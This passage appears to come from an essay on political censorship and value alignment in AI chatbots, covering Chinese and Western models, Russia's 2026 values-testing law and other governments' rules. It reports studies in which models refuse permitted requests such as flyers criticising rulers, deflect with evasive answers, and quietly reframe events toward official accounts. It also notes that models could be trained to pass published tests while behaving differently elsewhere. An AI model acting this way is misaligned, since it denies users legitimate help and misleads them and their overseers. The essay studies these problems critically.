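When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese, refusals were 29 points higher for requests that involved organising other people, almost the same increase as in English. But the gap in refusals between requests set in China and those set abroad shrank from 62 points to about 20. Going by refusals alone, the models would seem to discriminate much less in Chinese.

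Part of the explanation is deflection, which made up 23 per cent of the Chinese-language political answers and 2 per cent of the English ones. A delivery driver in Changsha who asks how to start a petition about benefits might get a polite paragraph on citizens' right to express their opinions in accordance with the law, with advice to contact the proper department. The reply doesn't explain how to start a petition, but a researcher who counts refusals would record that the model answered.

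For some grievances, official channels may be the quickest and safest course, and a good friend might recommend them. That advice looks evasive when the same model offers a driver in Madrid a plan for collecting signatures. Counting deflections as failures to help widened the gap in Chinese, but it remained smaller than in English, and nobody has explained the remaining difference. The Chinese results are also less certain, because two AI reviewers had classified the answers and no one had yet resolved their disagreements.

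Pan and Xu had found similar behaviour. When they asked a Chinese model about internet censorship, its answer was that the government "manages the Internet in accordance with the law", with no mention of the system that blocks foreign sites. They counted such answers as inaccurate rather than as refusals. Their method detected refusals by searching for set phrases in answers of up to 100 characters, so it would have missed a long, polite evasion.

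### From refusing to reframing

A model can also answer fully and give the government's version. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, looked for this in models that describe pictures in words. They showed seven Chinese and two Western models 200 politically sensitive or related images, from Hong Kong's protests to portraits of Mao, and for some subjects they also asked about a person or event by name. Another AI model then judged the 21,708 answers on several points, including whether each was a refusal and whether it advanced the Chinese government's official account. One answer described the column of tanks near Tiananmen Square in 1989 as a "military parade", and another called a detention facility in Xinjiang a vocational training centre.

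The most striking result comes from four successive models in Alibaba's Qwen series:

| Model | Released | Refused | Advanced the official account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | August 2024 | 9.0% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | January 2025 | 5.4% | 7.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | September 2025 | 2.0% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | November 2025 | 4.6% | 33.0% |

Readers who get a refusal at least know that there is something to look up elsewhere, but those who get a reframed answer, such as one about a training centre, have no such warning. A search for typical refusal phrases, similar to the methods used in earlier studies, caught only 4.6 per cent of the reframed answers.

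Yang and colleagues repeated Pan and Xu's check on sensitivity. On highly sensitive images, Chinese models gave the official account in 18.4 per cent of answers and Western models in 5.9 per cent. On less sensitive images, the rates were 3.5 and 0.4 per cent. Asking in Chinese instead of English roughly tripled the odds of getting the official account from every kind of model, including Western ones.

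The trend is limited evidence because it rests on only four models, which differ in size and, in the last case, in basic design. The newer models also wrote about four times as much, which gave the judges more text in which to find a slant, and they may recognise more of the people and events in the pictures. A model that sees only "a crowd in a square" cannot give the official account of what the crowd was doing. The overall gap between Chinese and Western models depended heavily on which AI did the judging, with a ratio of 3.2 under one judge and 1.6 under the other, and it was not statistically significant once the researchers corrected for multiple tests. Human experts often disagreed about which answers were slanted. However, the AI judges missed more than half of the cases that most of the experts flagged, so the true rates may be higher.

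Chinese companies have not given up refusing requests. These models are all small, whereas Qwen3.8 Max, a later and larger model from the same company, was one of the four that together refused 86 per cent of the requests set in China. For the average to be that high, each of the four must have refused at least 44 per cent. Refusal probably also depends on the kind of request, because a developer can have a model give the official account of an event, but there is no official version of a petition for it to write instead of the one the user wanted.

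### Chinese state media in American models

Western models lean towards the official account in Chinese, although no rule requires them to. Waight and colleagues offer a good explanation. They found 3.1 million documents in an open training collection that overlapped with scripted or curated state media, and only 12 per cent of those documents came from a known government or news site. The wording had spread across the rest of the web, so a developer who excluded every such site would still take in most of it.

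OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their training data, so the researchers tested indirectly whether it included Chinese state media. They took 20-word phrases typical of state media, gave commercial models the first ten words and checked whether they produced the rest. GPT and Claude models completed between 3 and almost 10 per cent of the phrases, a rate at least as high as for phrases common on the Chinese web generally. This suggests that the training data included the state media text.

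The experiment with Llama 2 compared further training on scripted news with further training on other state-controlled news from the same dates and on the same subjects, and on ordinary Chinese web pages that matched neither kind of official text. All three made the model more favourable to the Chinese government, and the scripted news did so most. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the copy trained on ordinary web pages both answered that it was. The copy trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democratic country.

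This comparison bears on the claim of difference. If real public support fully explained the shift in the model, ordinary web pages should have moved it as far as the government's scripts did. They moved it only part of the way, so real opinion, or at least the opinion that survives censorship, may explain that part. The rest of the shift came from text that officials had written or arranged.

The researchers then put the same questions to commercial models in Chinese and English. Nine research assistants compared pairs of GPT-3.5's answers without knowing which was which, and picked the Chinese one as more favourable to China's government about 75 per cent of the time. On questions that were not about China, they picked it about half the time, as expected from guessing. An AI judge picked the Chinese answer as more favourable in 84 per cent of cases for GPT-4o and 88 per cent for Claude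 Opus. The pattern also appeared with real users' questions about Xi Jinping or the party. These models are no longer current, but the researchers report repeating the comparison with the newest ones available when the article appeared.

Nobody can remove state media from GPT-4o's training data to test the explanation, so for commercial models it remains an inference. I think it is the best one available, because the experiment with Llama shows that the mechanism works. The mechanism doesn't require anyone to intend to influence the models, and Waight and colleagues think the influence has so far been indirect and unintentional, with officials writing for Chinese readers and their text ending up in training data.

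### Criticising a king from Australia

American models also sometimes refuse to criticise authoritarian rulers. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026), published in July by the Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews Meta's decisions about online posts, examined ten commercial models, most of them American. The Board, sending every request from Australia, asked for flyers and poems criticising the authorities in ten places. Five enforce laws against such criticism (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey), and five do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States). According to the Board's *An Export We Don't Want*, the models refused 34 per cent of requests about the first group and 14 per cent about the second.

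In August, Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* that Claude Sonnet 4 wrote all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles, but none against Xi Jinping, the Saudi crown prince or the king of Thailand. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick wrote every flyer against Turkey's president and none against Xi or the kings of Thailand and Cambodia.

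Nearly all of Gemini 3 Pro's refusals about Thailand and Cambodia referred to criminal restrictions or laws against insulting the monarch, rather than to the reverence for a king that a defender of cultural difference might cite. Those laws do not stop someone in Brisbane from printing a flyer. A model's stated reason for refusing is weak evidence of why it refused. Still, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Nowe badanie ujawnia ukrytą cenzurę sztucznej inteligencji*, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 gave a similar reason for declining to criticise the Saudi government. Protecting Beijing is unlikely to explain that refusal, so the example supports the suspicion that general caution about repressive countries explains some of what Liu and colleagues found.

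Fortune (2026) reported that the Board could not determine the causes. One possible cause is concern for users. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) includes a refusal in which Claude Opus 4 warned that protest materials could put people at risk. That is a sensible warning for a student in Bangkok, but she might still prefer to have the flyer and decide for herself.

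Local law cannot explain the figures for Taiwan, where people may criticise their leaders freely. Rzeczpospolita reported that the models refused 24 per cent of requests about Taiwan, compared with 19 per cent of those about Turkey, and that Claude Opus 4 refused 82.5 per cent of requests about Taiwan. Perhaps these models learned that Taiwan is a sensitive subject but not who considers it sensitive.

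Two American models, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast, refused none of the requests. Gemini 3 Pro refused much more often than Gemini 3 Flash, but Google makes both under the same laws, so neither culture nor government rules explain the difference between them.

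## Russia's values check and what other governments require

On 26 July 2026 Vladimir Putin signed Federal Law No. 243-FZ, Russia's first law devoted to artificial intelligence. Under the law, a developer who wants official status for a large AI model needs confirmation that the model conforms to traditional Russian spiritual and moral values. Developers who do not seek the status do not need this confirmation. China's rules, by contrast, apply to public chatbots in general, and tradition rarely appears in them.

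### What a developer gets for passing

The law covers large foundation models, which are general-purpose programs that other software can build on. According to Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026), a model counts if it has at least one billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. This threshold is low, since even the small Qwen models that described pictures of Tiananmen Square had seven billion or more. The Russian law firm Firm.One (2026) gives YandexGPT, Sber's GigaChat, ChatGPT and DeepSeek as examples.

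A developer can apply for one of two statuses, sovereign or national. For either, the Russian state or Russian citizens without a second nationality must control more than half the votes in the company. The model must run in Russian-owned data centres in Russia, and it must conform to both Russian law and the traditional values. The other conditions differ:

| Condition | Sovereign model | National model |
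|---|---|---|
| Control | A Russian company controls every stage of development | A Russian company controls the essential characteristics |
| Foreign components | The model must be fully Russian | Allowed under an open licence |
| Repeatability | The developer must be able to repeat the whole process, including training | No such condition |
| Computing power (draft of November 2026) | At least 4 exaflops in each cluster | At least 1 exaflop in each cluster |

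An exaflop is a quintillion calculations a second, roughly what a supercomputer can do. The national status exists because Russian developers rely on foreign models. *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* (bne IntelliNews, 2026) reports that almost all of Russia's major models are based on foreign ones. When the government was preparing the bill, the developer MWS AI told the newspaper Kommersant that building a competitive model from scratch would cost "hundreds of billions of roubles" with no guarantee of comparable quality (*Model of Behaviour*, 2026).

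The state news agency RIA Novosti lists the rewards as financial, property, guarantee and information support, along with permission to train on data from federal and regional government systems. Developers with either status may also train on copyrighted works that they obtained lawfully or that anyone can freely access. The news agency Interfax (2026) reported that the deputy prime minister, Dmitry Grigorenko, said the government wanted to "colour" Russian AI in order to support it.

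Earlier drafts were more coercive. The version Kommersant saw required certification by two security agencies, the Federal Security Service (FSB) and the Federal Service for Technical and Export Control (FSTEC). In return, phone makers might have had to preinstall the approved models on every smartphone and tablet. According to Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the adopted text "primarily acts as an incentive to developers".

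So a Russian company may offer a chatbot that has neither sovereign nor national status and never take the values test. But the government can reserve certain fields for sovereign or national models. Digital Economy, an industry body, has named education and public services as the first fields for introducing these models. According to sl.legal's *Russia adopted its first AI law* (2026), a model already operating in a reserved field on 1 March 2027 could stay until 1 September 2032 if its data remain in Russia.

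If the government reserved schools for chatbots that had passed the check, a company selling a maths tutor would eventually have to pass it or leave that market. The check would still technically be voluntary for the company, but schools would give pupils only chatbots that had passed.

Even developers who never apply must obey existing laws that enforce some of the state's values. Courts have fined streaming services for breaking the ban on "propaganda" of non-traditional sexual relations. The news outlet RTVI mentions fines of 1 million roubles for Okko in 2024 and, for Kinopoisk, 3 million in 2025 and 3.5 million in 2026.

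### The seventeen values of decree 809

The law names the traditional values without listing them. Putin had already done that in presidential decree 809 of November 2022. The technology site CNews (2026), in *Russian AIs will be checked for spirituality and morality*, quotes the list, which has seventeen items if one counts the pairs as single values:

- life, dignity, and human rights and freedoms;
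- patriotism, civic-mindedness, and service to the Fatherland and responsibility for its fate;
- high moral ideals, a strong family, and creative labour;
- the priority of the spiritual over the material;
- humanism, mercy, justice, collectivism, and mutual help and respect;
- historical memory and the continuity of generations;
- the unity of the peoples of Russia.

Russia's list is closer to what people ordinarily mean by a culture than China's twelve values are. Lee Kuan Yew could have cited the strong family and collectivism in his interviews. But most Norwegians would also endorse life, dignity, mercy and justice, so the claim of difference has to rest on a few distinctive items or on the weight Russians give to each value. The list gives little information about those weights, since its only ranking puts the spiritual above the material.

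Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether to take a well-paid job in another city or stay near her sick mother. The values of a strong family and the priority of the spiritual over the material favour staying, while creative labour might favour going. A sensible adviser would ask her some questions first, and people in Russia would disagree about what she should do, as people do elsewhere.

Now suppose her brother has received a call-up notice and asks a chatbot whether he can lawfully refuse to serve. The answer may depend on whether the chatbot puts service to the Fatherland ahead of life, mercy and human rights, and the government has a direct interest in that choice. An examiner could mark the chatbot down for explaining his legal options and cite service to the Fatherland, which is on the list, as the reason.

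The other half of the check, conformity with Russian law, may matter more than the values. Since March 2022 it has been illegal in Russia to "discredit" the armed forces. A model could therefore fail over an answer about the war in Ukraine even if the values test included no political questions. As in China, the government can control political answers without making any claim about culture.

### How the test changed between August and November

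In August 2026 officials and companies were discussing a system of several laboratories, according to the business newspaper Vedomosti (2026), in *Testing laboratories will check the spirituality and morality of AI*. On 27 November the Ministry of Digital Development published a draft government decree with a different arrangement:

| | Plan under discussion in August | Draft decree and accompanying rules, November |
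|---|---|---|
| Who runs the tests | Several laboratories that the state has vetted | One institute of the Russian Academy of Sciences |
| Main methods | Benchmarks, and attempts to trick the model past its safeguards | Test tasks and reference data, with AI models helping to mark the answers |
| Who decides on the status | The Ministry of Digital Development | The government commission on digital development |

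A benchmark here is a set of test questions with model answers. The company Yandex had offered the government a plan for a national benchmark in August, but CNews reported that nobody had yet decided who would be responsible for its content. The industry suggested a joint commission of officials, companies and experts.

Under the November proposals, the process would go roughly like this:

1. The developer tests its own model and sends the results to the Ivannikov Institute for System Programming, with a description of the model's algorithms, components and training.
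2. The institute puts questions to the model through its programming interface. Kommersant's *Model "sovereignty" will cost AI developers almost 500 million roubles* reports that the developer must allow any number of questions on any subject.
3. If the institute's conclusion is positive, the developer applies to the ministry, which checks the documents and asks the security agencies for their agreement.
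4. The government commission decides, on the recommendation of its AI subcommission. If it approves, the ministry adds the model to a public register.

CNews calls the institute an independent laboratory. It is independent of the companies, which matters when they have money at stake. But it belongs to a state academy, and the federal budget would pay for the tests, so it is unlikely to overrule the government about what Russians value.

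The draft deserves some credit because its test tasks would be public, according to TV Rain, the independent broadcaster that found the text on the government's website. If the reference answers were public too, a historian could read a question about Stalin's purges and dispute the approved answer. But companies could also train their models to pass the published tasks and behave differently elsewhere, though the institute, with its unlimited access, might catch some of this.

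The tasks would change at most once a year, whereas Chinese companies must update their keyword lists every week. A test on that schedule is better suited to subjects on which the state's position is settled, such as the family, the Second World War and the annexation of Crimea, than to suppressing news of a recent protest.

Different AI models can give quite different results when marking the same answers, as Yang and colleagues found. If they disagree about whether an answer follows Beijing's official account, they will probably disagree more about whether it shows enough mercy.

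At the end of November these rules were still drafts open for public comment, and the government planned to bring them into force on 1 March 2027. It had not decided which fields would be limited to approved models. According to the August summary from sl.legal, the authorities had introduced no specific penalties for breaking the law. The rules' practical effect will depend mostly on the reference answers, because the seventeen values are abstract enough to support either a mild test or a severe one.

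### What developers are worried about

In August, people in the industry mostly accepted the idea of outside testing but objected to the criteria. Alexei Borshchov, who designs AI projects at the Russian software group Avandoc, told Vedomosti that nobody can translate civic-mindedness, justice or historical memory directly into technical tasks. He thought companies could agree only on procedure, such as a common set of provocative questions, a record of which version of a model the laboratory tested, and results that others could reproduce.

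Those things are worth having, but they would not solve his problem, because a laboratory can reproduce a result without learning whether its reference answer was a good account of justice. Dmitry Ivankov of the software company SKB Kontur asked for more, including a clear statement of which answers are acceptable and how the examiners will treat ambiguous ones.

The lawyer Dmitry Galantsev feared "selective application". If the criteria depend on judgement, an examiner can pass one company and fail another that gave much the same answers, and neither can easily show the decision was wrong. He proposed rival laboratories, an appeals panel from outside the industry, certificates that expire, and a public register of the laboratories' conclusions.

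The November draft names a single institute, which goes against the first of these proposals. The ministry's estimates include the cost of disputing results, so developers would have some way to object, but this is weaker than an appeal to an outside panel. The public register is for models that gain a status, so if a company's model failed because of one answer about historical memory, its competitors might never learn what the answer was.

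The direct costs look modest. The ministry put them at 498 million roubles over six years and counted 1,490 potentially affected developers, or about 334,000 roubles each. But that count includes everyone who owns registered Russian software with AI features, and few of them are likely to have an exaflop of computing power. The burden will fall mainly on a handful of large companies, for whom losing state contracts would cost far more than completing the paperwork.

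Karen Kazaryan, who directs the Internet Research Institute, was less concerned. He thought the state should set the final criteria and that consulting companies on them was normal practice. Consulting companies is reasonable for safety rules, since they know most about the technology, but it is less reassuring for values, since a software company knows no more about mercy than its customers do. A ministry, security agencies, a software institute and a government commission also have roles in the process, and they are an odd choice for judging what the peoples of Russia hold sacred.

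### Putin's case for Russian values in AI

Putin defended the policy at a conference in Moscow on 26 November with an argument more openly cultural than anything in China's AI rules. TASS's *IN BRIEF* quotes him as warning that a model trained on foreign values "subtly prompts" those values to millions of people. He called for more digitised Russian training material for the sake of "the sovereignty of our thinking and our values".

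Good evidence supports the first part of this argument. The experiments with Llama showed that models pick up attitudes from their training, and a model trained mostly on English text may well treat American assumptions as common sense. It is harder to say whether chatbots then change what millions of Russians value, but the concern is reasonable.

But the argument also applies to the Russian government. A chatbot that can quietly spread a Californian company's values can do the same with those of decree 809, including to Russians who do not hold them. Anyone worried about hidden influence on people's thinking has a reason to want several models with different leanings that are disclosed to users. Putin instead wanted Russia to control the behaviour of its own models, which replaces one influence with another and assumes that all Russians share the state's values.

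The rules for national models also do little to address his worry. A Russian company can take a foreign open model, train it further in Russia and then pass a test of its answers. If the original model was Chinese, it may still behave as its Chinese developers trained it to, for example by refusing to discuss Taiwan, and a test about Russian values might not reveal this.

Putin had a stronger case when he warned that foreigners might press a "button" and stop everything working. Many Western technology companies left Russia after the invasion of Ukraine, so the danger of losing a service is real. That danger justifies keeping the computers and expertise in Russia, but not a values test, because a chatbot in a Moscow data centre would keep running whether or not its answers favoured collectivism.

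According to Kommersant, he also wanted Russia to preserve its identity and to prove the advantage of its values. Claiming that Russia's values are better goes further than asking others to respect a difference or saying that the values suit Russians.

### A customer's conditions in Washington

A column in Vedomosti, *Cultural Firmware*, describes Russia's plan as part of a general movement from globalisation towards national identity, but makes an exception for the European Union, whose rules rest on legal norms. Other governments have begun to object to what chatbots say, though not all of them on cultural grounds.

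The clearest contrast is the United States, where President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, on 23 July 2025. The order lets federal agencies buy only language models that follow two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model must be truthful and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", it must not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). This second principle also bars developers from deliberately building in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

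Trump justified the order by appealing to neutrality, and did not argue that Americans have their own truth. Some of the order's complaints are fair. One is that an image generator changed the race or sex of historical figures such as America's founders, which almost anyone would call a mistake. But the only ideology the order names as an example of dogma is DEI, which the president's opponents tend to support. Its description of DEI includes "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism", which are subjects of ordinary academic dispute. A government that decides which side of a dispute counts as neutral is claiming authority over that dispute, even if it does not claim that its culture is different.

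Like the Russian law, the order applies to what the state buys, and companies can sell whatever they like to everyone else. It differs in how officials check compliance. The White House budget office's December 2025 guidance, memorandum M-26-04, relies mainly on documents. Agencies are to obtain material such as a vendor's acceptable-use policy and a description of the model, and to ensure that users can report bad answers. No federal institute compares a model's answers with a list of approved ones. A company that breaks the terms and does not fix the problem can lose the contract and have to pay for removing its model.

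This policy can do harm. A company that wants federal contracts may train one model for all its customers, so the government's idea of neutrality could reach people who never deal with a federal agency. The same could happen in Russia. But an American company that loses a contract can challenge the decision in court, and American newspapers can call the whole policy foolish.

### A question about Modi and fifty posts in Turkey

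In February 2024, India's government objected to a single answer from Google's Gemini. A user had asked whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist, and Gemini replied that he had been accused of policies some experts characterised as fascist. It gave more evasive answers to the same question about Donald Trump and Volodymyr Zelensky. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, a junior technology minister, said the answer about Modi broke India's rules for online platforms.

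In an advisory on 1 March, weeks before a general election, the technology ministry told platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering Indians any AI model that was unreliable or still being tested. It also told them to make sure that their models did not show bias or threaten the integrity of elections. After start-ups protested, the ministry replaced the advisory on 15 March, dropping the demand for permission and asking for warning labels on unreliable models.

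Indian officials had a reasonable complaint about unequal treatment, similar to Mahathir's about double standards. They did not need to appeal to Indian culture to make it, and the advisory lists no Indian values. They could have addressed the complaint by asking Google to answer frankly about all three leaders. Instead, they required permission before launch, which gave the government far more power than the complaint could justify, and they dropped that requirement within two weeks.

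Turkey acted against individual posts after they appeared. In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's platform X, produced vulgar replies about President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, the republic's founder Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, and religious values. Ankara's chief prosecutor asked for restrictions on grounds of public order, and on 9 July a criminal court ordered that access to about fifty posts be blocked. Insulting the president is a crime in Turkey, punishable by up to four years in prison.

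Culture plays a part here, since many Turks would be sincerely offended by insults to their religion or to Atatürk. Protecting a serving president from insult is different, because voters need to be able to speak rudely about him. The court covered both in one order, but it did not tell Musk's company what values to train into Grok, so this was censorship of particular statements rather than a value mandate.

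Of these four governments, only Russia's tests a model against a list of its people's supposed values:

| | Russia, 2026 law and November draft | United States, 2025 order | India, March 2024 advisories | Turkey, July 2025 court order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who names the values | The president, in decree 809 | The president, in the order | No list; the ministry cites bias, unlawful content and elections | No list; prosecutors and a court apply existing law |
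| Who is bound | Developers who seek sovereign or national status | Companies that sell language models to federal agencies | Online platforms and AI services, though the advisory's legal force was doubtful | X, for the posts in question |
| Cost of non-compliance | No status, and so no state support or access to reserved fields | Loss of the contract and the cost of removing the model | A threat of prosecution under existing law | Blocked posts; possible criminal proceedings |
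| Appeal | Developers can contest test results; no outside panel | Contract appeals boards and federal courts | None in the advisories; ordinary courts | Objection to another judge, then the Constitutional Court |
| Is culture invoked? | Yes, explicitly | No; the claim is neutrality | No | Partly, through religious values |

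## Where the cultural claim has substance

Researchers with no stake in decree 809 have measured how far Putin is right that foreign models carry foreign values.

### Placing a model among populations

The usual method is to ask a model questions from an international survey and compare its answers with those of people in each country. Durmus and colleagues did this in 2023. In 2024, Tao and colleagues placed five GPT models on a cultural map of 107 countries and found them closest to the English-speaking and Protestant European countries.

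Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, rebuilt the map with 88 countries and twelve models, including four Chinese models and one made for Arabic speakers. They used ten survey questions on subjects such as trust in other people, the importance of God and whether abortion can be justified. They averaged each country's answers to each question, then reduced the ten averages to two coordinates using principal component analysis, a standard statistical technique. One runs from "survival" values, which put security first, to "self-expression" values, and the other from traditional to secular values. They placed each model on the map by applying the same calculation to its ten answers.

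Ten of the twelve models answered enough questions to be given a position, and all ten, including the Chinese ones, were in the self-expressive half. Of the other two, Llama 3.1 refused the questions on homosexuality and abortion, and the Arabic model refused one about national pride.

The exact positions deserve less trust. When Nguyen and Ahmad merely made their instructions friendlier or more combative, one model moved by 2.4 units, about as far as some countries are from each other. They then computed a noise-to-signal ratio for each model and question:

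(σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture

The ratio adds the variation in a model's answers between identical runs to the variation when the wording changes, then divides the sum by the variation between models. It exceeded 1 in 49 of 117 cases, so when one model seems more Danish than another, the difference is often just noise.

But the ratio's denominator measures differences among the models, not between models and countries. If all twelve models gave the same answer about abortion, the ratio would rise sharply, even if hardly anyone in Jordan agreed with them. So the result undermines fine distinctions between models much more than it undermines the finding that they lean the same way.

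### How much a prompt changes

Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, tested more recent models on 101 World Values Survey questions, in 13 combinations of language and country. They compared each model's answer with the full distribution of human answers. For questions with ordered options, they measured the average distance between people's answers and the model's on a scale from 0 to 1. If 62 per cent of people say yes and the rest say no, a model that says yes is 0.38 away and one that says no is 0.62 away.

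Even the better answer leaves a gap of 0.38, because a single answer cannot match a divided public. Part of every gap in the study therefore reflects disagreement within a country, which no adaptation could remove. A model trained to give "the Indian answer" may also hide the views of Indians who disagree. *Aligned but Flattened* (2026) treats this trade-off between cultural alignment and diversity as a problem in its own right.

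Without any cue about country, and in English, the models' answers were between 0.31 and 0.37 away from those of the matching population. The table shows how much closer four kinds of prompt brought them, with negative numbers where the answers moved further away:

| Model | Local language only | User's country stated | Model plays a person from there | Model predicts a person's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
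| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Asking in the local language made three of the four models slightly worse. This conflicts with *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025), which reports that language can significantly steer models towards a country's opinions. The two studies used different models and questions, so the effect may not generalize.

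Asking for a prediction worked best, but GPT-5.4 still closed only about a fifth of its gap. Most of the improvement was on religion, gender roles and work, while questions about democracy and trust in institutions stayed difficult. The survey answers from China and Russia are also a doubtful target, since people there gave them under censorship.

A model that can predict what most Jordanians would say about religion evidently contains some knowledge of Jordan. But it should not necessarily use that prediction when a particular Jordanian asks for advice, because she may not be religious. Stating the user's country has only a small effect on a model's answers. This looks like a failure if the aim is to match national averages, but it may be more respectful to individual users.

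### What users lose

A chatbot can harm users when its answers to ordinary requests ignore their culture. Suppose a woman in Kerala asks about contraception, and her mother-in-law runs the household and pays for its medicines. Advice to "discuss it with your partner and your doctor" overlooks the mother-in-law's role. If the woman's father dies and she asks who inherits the house, the answer depends partly on her religion, because India has different inheritance laws for different religious communities. A Muslim with diabetes who intends to fast during Ramadan needs to know how to do it as safely as possible, or why she in particular should not. A Korean who wants help writing to his father-in-law needs the right verb endings, or the letter will be rude even if its contents are kind.

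*Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (Hamna, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of health chatbots built around problems like the first one. The project, Samiksha, began with interviews at five Indian civil-society organisations. Fifteen paid workers then wrote questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam and judged three models' answers for clarity, helpfulness, completeness and accuracy. The questions reflected stigma, family relations, myths and a shortage of local services, which translated medical exams leave out. The researchers also had AI models mark the answers. The AI models' scores were very consistent and fell within a narrow range, while the human judges responded more to nuances of language.

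The fifteen were aged 19 to 36, all but one had been to university, and all used chatbots regularly, so they were not typical Indian patients. The organisations partly made up for this, because many of them work with poor and rural people. The Collective Intelligence Project's *The Road to the India AI Impact Summit* also describes a later stage in which experts checked a sample of the workers' judgements. Karya, the Indian organisation that recruited the workers, says Samiksha has since collected over 20,000 questions.

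When AI models answer poorly in a small language, its speakers can lose the language itself. Chameli, a speaker of one such language, told the Indian magazine Shaastra that Hindi and Santhali might erase her language, because young people find it much easier to communicate digitally in those two. Poor service gives speakers a reason to stop using their language, which leaves developers with less text and less reason to improve the service.

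These harms are a reason for adaptation, but not for a lower standard of rights. Doctors in Oslo and Kochi can have the same duty to their patients and still need to say different things, which is Wong's point about applying the same values in different conditions.

### A regional model paid for by a government

Singapore's government, which once wrote a list of values for its citizens, now funds a language model for Southeast Asia. *SEA-LION* (Ng, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), short for Southeast Asian Languages in One Network, presents the work of AI Singapore, a national programme at the National University of Singapore.

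The team trains existing models further on text from the region. According to *OpenSeal* (2026), the team trained one version, built on Google's Gemma, on about 500 billion tokens (words or parts of words) in eleven languages, and another, built on Alibaba's Qwen, on about 100 billion in seven. AI Singapore's *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026) describes the latest models, built on NVIDIA's Nemotron 3. The extra training raised the smaller model's score on SEA-HELM, a set of tests in Southeast Asian languages, from 46.06 to 51.57, and the larger one's from 49.30 to 63.44.

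These are substantial gains, and the technical report calls them gains in capability. They do not show that the model's moral judgements have moved closer to those of Filipinos or Thais. A model might explain a Thai proverb perfectly and still rely on Californian values when advising someone whether to follow it.

AI Singapore's staff, rather than a ministry with a list of approved values, choose the texts, languages and training examples. The mix of texts then determines the model's answers on questions where Indonesian Muslims and Thai Buddhists disagree, though nobody has debated what those answers should be. Adding more local text may also add more official text, as Waight and colleagues' findings suggest, because the media in several of the region's countries are not free. A version built on Qwen may keep some of the restrictions set by Qwen's Chinese developer.

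A model can receive public funding without becoming a government mouthpiece, just as a university can. But Singapore's government could attach conditions to its money. Kausikan's answer is that dissatisfied Singaporeans can vote the government out, but a Vietnamese user of the model has no vote in Singapore.

### A community that keeps its own recordings

*The Development of a Labelled te reo Māori-English Bilingual Database* (2022) describes Te Hiku Media, in New Zealand, as a charity that belongs to and serves Māori. In 2018, Māori speakers recorded and annotated 300 hours of their language in ten days for a Te Hiku project. *Power to the People?* (2022) reports that this data was enough to build tools such as spell-checkers and speech recognition.

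The recordings were also valuable to technology companies. Under the usual ideas of open data, anyone could have obtained them, so the community had to act to keep them from the companies. It insisted that any project using Māori data must directly benefit Māori and be carried out by them. It argued that sharing the data would let businesses with no connection to the language shape its future.

*Socially Responsible Data for Large Multilingual Language Models* (2024) describes what Māori call data sovereignty as holding anyone who uses Māori data to the laws and standards of the Māori people, not those of the colonial government. Chinese officials invoke sovereignty to keep others out of a state's affairs, whereas Māori, who have no state of their own, invoke it against companies and, if necessary, against the state. The governments at Bangkok left little room for such claims within their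 own borders.

Te Hiku also claims much less authority, since it controls recordings that people chose to give it. Although it is a Māori charity, some Māori may disagree with its decisions. They might, for example, prefer to have a large company's speech recogniser for free now than a better-governed one later. Te Hiku cannot fine them for recording their own voices and giving the recordings to Google.

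The project's achievement is that Māori decide who may build with their language. It produced hours of speech and working tools, so it is very little help in deciding what a chatbot should say on a moral question.

Language projects can also raise Narayan's question about who decides what counts as tradition. *Vavanagi* (2026) describes a platform run by speakers of Hula, a language of Papua New Guinea with about 10,000 speakers. Volunteers translate sentences and record their voices, and elders review the results. Elders are an obvious choice as reviewers, but their corrections may remove from the record the Hula spoken by young people who have moved to town and mix it with Tok Pisin, the country's dominant common language.

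### Asking the public for rules

Some companies have asked the public directly what principles an AI should follow. Constitutional AI, a method developed at Anthropic, trains a model to follow a written set of principles called a constitution. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) based the principles on public input. According to *C3AI* (2025), people submitted and voted on statements about how an AI should behave, and the researchers used the votes to select statements, grouped and rewrote them by hand, and trained a model on the result.

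*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) reports that this model performed at least as well as one trained on Anthropic's own constitution. It also objects that the process is a kind of majority rule, since principles that most participants liked also govern those who rejected them. Another weak point is that four researchers from Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project did the rewriting, so their edits could undo what a participant had won in the vote. According to *C3AI*, nobody had yet investigated how closely a model trained this way follows any particular principle.

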